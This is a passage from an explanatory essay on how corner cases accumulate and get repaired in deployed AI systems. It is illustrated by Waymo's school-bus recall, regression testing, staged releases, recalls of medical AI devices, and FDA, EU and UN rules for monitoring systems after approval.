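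Repairs can also create corner cases. If a fraction c of repairs each add a new one, U settles at a/(b(1 − c)). It settles at 32 kinds instead of 24 if a quarter of repairs do this, and at 48 if half do. If every repair adds one, U keeps growing by 12 a year.

Updates that add features or improve performance can do the same. Suppose a company starts updating its software more often, which raises b from 0.5 to 0.75 but adds six new kinds a year. U then settles at 18/0.75 = 24, the same level as before, despite the faster repairs.

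All these numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure because U includes situations that nobody has found. A constant b also overstates how well the engineers do if the risk has a heavy tail, since rare situations take longest to notice. On the other hand, 24 rare situations may be much less dangerous than 24 common ones.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is extended. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars driving past such buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases in the first months of the 2025–26 school year. In one of them, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls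 certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), a student had allegedly just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blamed a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet had by mid-September. The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it could wrongly classify its own car as blocking a school bus when the car was waiting for the bus, and drive on to clear the way. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before.

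On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 mph and then driving on before a school bus's stop arm had folded back, which the company later identified as the first known case. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a news outlet reported an incident in Atlanta. According to a letter from NHTSA to Waymo, the car in Atlanta came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near students getting off, and turned left around it.

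On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. It installed the correction in stages from 5 to 17 November. The formal recall of 3,067 cars followed on 10 December, after every car had received the new software. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

The repair took 89 days from the faulty release, or 56 days from the first known case. If 12 new kinds of corner case appeared each year and a company removed each one within 89 days, only about three would be outstanding instead of 24.

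But Waymo cars kept passing school buses. On 20 November, the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and a district spokesperson said the company refused (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had issued 20 citations by 1 December. The total reached 24 by mid-January (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The NTSB opened an investigation on 23 January 2026 (Education Week, 2026).

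One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January that stopped correctly for a school bus, before any other vehicle did. The car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

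The November correction was meant to stop the software from moving off to clear the way for a bus, but it could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the August fault, the last on 14 November. The reports from Atlanta also go back to May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Driving past a school bus therefore seems to have had several causes, so engineers could remove one and still see the same behaviour.

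### NHTSA's query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. It will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

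The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* reports that the company also supports further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time. The lack of citations is encouraging because it covers more than four months of school and Austin's buses carry cameras. But the claim comes from Waymo, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

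A query can lead NHTSA to seek another recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed. Incidents can also become less frequent even if most of them happen after the correction. For example, if there were 9 incidents in the 89 days before the correction was complete and 11 in the 354 days between then and the query, the daily rate would have fallen by 69%. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled in the months after the correction, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

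Austin seems to have seen a partial improvement. Its school district reported about 19 violations in the first three months of the school year and about five in the next two, although those two months included the Christmas holidays. These figures don't match a count in which most incidents came after the correction, so NHTSA probably knows of many others, either from later in 2026 or from other places. The correction clearly did not end the behaviour, but without the dates and mileage, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell how much it helped.

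The NTSB's final report may explain more, but Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Waymo will probably have replaced the software many times by then.

### How an update weakens old evidence

Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. A release the following month made an old feature behave in a new way, which those miles had not tested. When engineers change one part of a system, parts they have not touched can receive different inputs and respond differently, so even a small change can make some of the system's operating record irrelevant.

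Engineers can recover much of the lost evidence with regression tests, which run the new version on situations the old one has already handled and compare the results. Suppose they replay 100 million recorded miles and the new version makes the same decisions in 99% of them. The old record still applies to those 99 million miles, but the other million count as untested. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week covers only about 20,000 miles a week in the conditions where the versions differ. At that rate, replacing the lost million would take about 50 weeks.

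Replays work best when the system's output does not affect what happens next. A stored brain scan stays the same whatever the stroke software reports, so engineers can run a new version on it and compare it exactly with the old one. Other drivers, however, react to what a car does. If a new version of driving software brakes earlier than the old one did, the recording no longer shows what the car behind would have done, and engineers need a simulator to continue. An insulin record has the same limitation, because a different dose would have changed the later glucose readings.

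Regression tests are most useful for keeping old faults from returning. Once engineers repair a corner case, they can add it to the tests for every future release. But the tests contain only situations that someone has recorded or imagined. An ordinary stop for a school bus is an obvious situation to include, and Waymo does not explain in its recall report why testing before the August release failed to reveal the change.

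Another check is staged release, in which the company installs the new version in a small part of the fleet, watches for problems and then extends it to more cars. If a fault appears while only 5% of the cars have the new software, it causes about 5% of the harm it would have caused across the whole fleet.

Trying a release on part of the fleet first works less well for rare faults, such as the one involving school buses. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the August release fell within 50 days. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A trial with 5% of the fleet would cover 100,000 miles a week, so two weeks would have had only a 15% chance of producing a citation. Reaching a 95% chance would have taken 36 weeks. Close monitoring might catch more cases than the police or the school cameras do, which would shorten the trial. Still, the August release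 took almost four weeks from its release date to reach wide use, and Waymo's first known case came after that.

When an update is a repair, releasing it in stages leaves some systems unrepaired for longer. Between 5 and 17 November, some Waymo cars were still running software that the company knew was faulty, and at least one citation dates from that period.

### How far and how fast a repair spreads

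Because Waymo owns every car in its school-bus recall, it knew which software version each car had, installed the correction itself and had no other owners to notify. Makers of insulin pumps and hospital software depend on other people to install corrections.

| | Company-owned cars | Patients' insulin pumps | Hospital software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the repair | The company | Usually the user, who installs an update, replaces the pump or follows a warning | The supplier or the hospital's computer staff |
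| What can delay it | Development and testing | Users who miss the notice, postpone the update or cannot stop using the pump | Local checks, old equipment and different versions at different hospitals |
| How the maker knows it is complete | Records from every car | Records from connected pumps, replies from users | Records from connected hospitals, replies from the others |
| What happens in the meantime | The company can restrict or suspend the service | The user still needs insulin | Specialists can read scans without the software |

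A company that owns its fleet can still take months to repair it. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped for a police officer directing traffic, then drove on after passing vehicles hid the officer from view, and collided with another vehicle. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September and finished in early November, about six months after the crash. Most of that time passed before the first car received the update. The school-bus repair took eight weeks from the first known case. For floods and freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive while engineers worked on the software.

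A pump maker cannot do the equivalent for everyone at once. If a correction removes 95% of a risk but only 80% of users install it, the total risk falls by 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, and the other fifth of users are as exposed as before. Some of them may have moved house, bought the pump second-hand or decided that an interruption to their insulin is worse than the fault. When the remedy is only a warning, as for Medtronic's pumps worn too high, users also have to remember it every day.

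Slow installation has one advantage. A maker that watches early reports can withdraw a faulty update before most people have it.

### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls give some idea of how often AI-enabled medical devices need repair after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60, about 6%, had been recalled at least once. MedTech Dive reports that the researchers counted 182 recall events, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delays or loss of function.

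The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as an event, so one underlying problem could account for several of the 182 events. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

Another study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled. The median time from approval to recall was 1.2 years, and the middle half of the recalls came 0.7 to 2.9 years after approval.

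These figures are weak evidence that most faults appear early and then run out, because many of the devices were new when the researchers counted. A device authorised in 2023 could not have had a recall in its fifth year by November 2024, so late recalls are missing from the data. The first study also estimated survival curves, which are better evidence on this question than the 43% or the median because they account for differences in how long each device was followed.

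A device without a recall may also have a fault that nobody has noticed. Software that misses blocked arteries will have a clean record if hospitals don't report the misses, and so will software that hardly any hospital uses. TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* points to the role of publicly traded firms, but these may sell more devices and receive more complaints. To estimate b, researchers would need to know when each fault began, when someone first noticed it and when the last affected user received the correction, and recall counts contain little of this.

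AI devices that were weakly tested before approval do seem more likely to be recalled. Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), which does not require makers to test them prospectively on people. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices in the second study (about 30%) had reported clinical performance studies, compared with roughly half of AI devices in general. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2026, also found that devices without information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. It estimated that problems with how people used a device roughly tripled the rate of recall, but the uncertainty range ran from no effect to a tenfold increase.

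Updates cause some of the recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* examined devices authorised between 1997 and March 2024 and found that software changes contributed substantially to recalls. This finding supports including c in the model but doesn't give its value.

### What regulators require after approval

A maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since the end of 2022, American law has also let makers submit a predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application. The agency finalized its guidance on such plans for AI devices at the end of 2024.

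These plans can raise b by removing a wait of months from each repair, and they require the maker to test every planned update. For example, a stroke program retrained for a new scanner might detect fewer bleeds near the skull, and a separate test on such bleeds would reveal this if the plan required one. A loss of accuracy would go unnoticed in any group of patients that the tests left out. The plans also cover only changes that the maker foresaw, so they do not shorten the wait to repair an unknown unknown, such as the first cartridge fault in a pump.

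To monitor devices in use, the FDA requires makers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. These reports reveal harm that someone connects with the device, such as the injuries from false blockage alarms on Tandem's Mobi pump, but they are likely to miss harm that goes unconnected, such as low glucose from a pump held too high.

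In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices that covers their whole life, including plans for monitoring performance. Later that year, it asked the public how makers and hospitals could measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect drift. Such measurements could reveal a gradual fall in accuracy before anyone reported an injury. For stroke software, they would work only if hospitals also followed up patients the program had not flagged.

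The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems, which include much medical AI, to collect and analyse data on performance throughout each system's life. The original deadlines for compliance were August 2026 and August 2027, depending on the type of system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved these to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. EU medical device law already requires makers of these devices to monitor them.

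Continuous data from many hospitals could reveal a corner case too rare for any one of them to recognise. If a program misread one in 5,000 scans from a certain scanner, a hospital with 1,000 such scans a year would see the error about once every five years, while 50 such hospitals would together see about ten a year. Pooled data would still omit missed strokes that no hospital reports to the supplier. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation.

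**American crash reporting.** Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve driving systems in advance, but it investigates defects afterwards. Under an order first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, the most serious within five days. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time.

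NHTSA learned of the school-bus problem from video from Atlanta rather than from reports under the same order, because none of the cars had hit anyone. Austin's bus cameras later documented many more cases. Crash reporting also misses cars that block an ambulance or stop for no reason, as many did in the San Francisco power cut. It reveals only the dangerous situations that end in a collision, which may be a small fraction of the total.

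**The UN regulation.** The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules scheduled a June 2026 vote on a regulation for automated driving systems. The draft would require manufacturers to have a system for managing safety, present a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor and report on vehicles in service. Manufacturers would report other safety-related events as well as crashes, so under a rule like this a regulator could have learned of the school-bus violations before anyone was hurt.

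It would depend on the manufacturer recognising the event. A car that drives past a bus because its software has misread the signals may record an uneventful trip. The remote worker's wrong answer on 12 January would have looked like a routine, resolved request in the log. Regulators could find such cases by comparing the company's records with an independent source, such as bus cameras. The United States does not adopt UN regulations of this type directly, so approval under the new rule would not by itself impose these duties on Waymo's American fleet.
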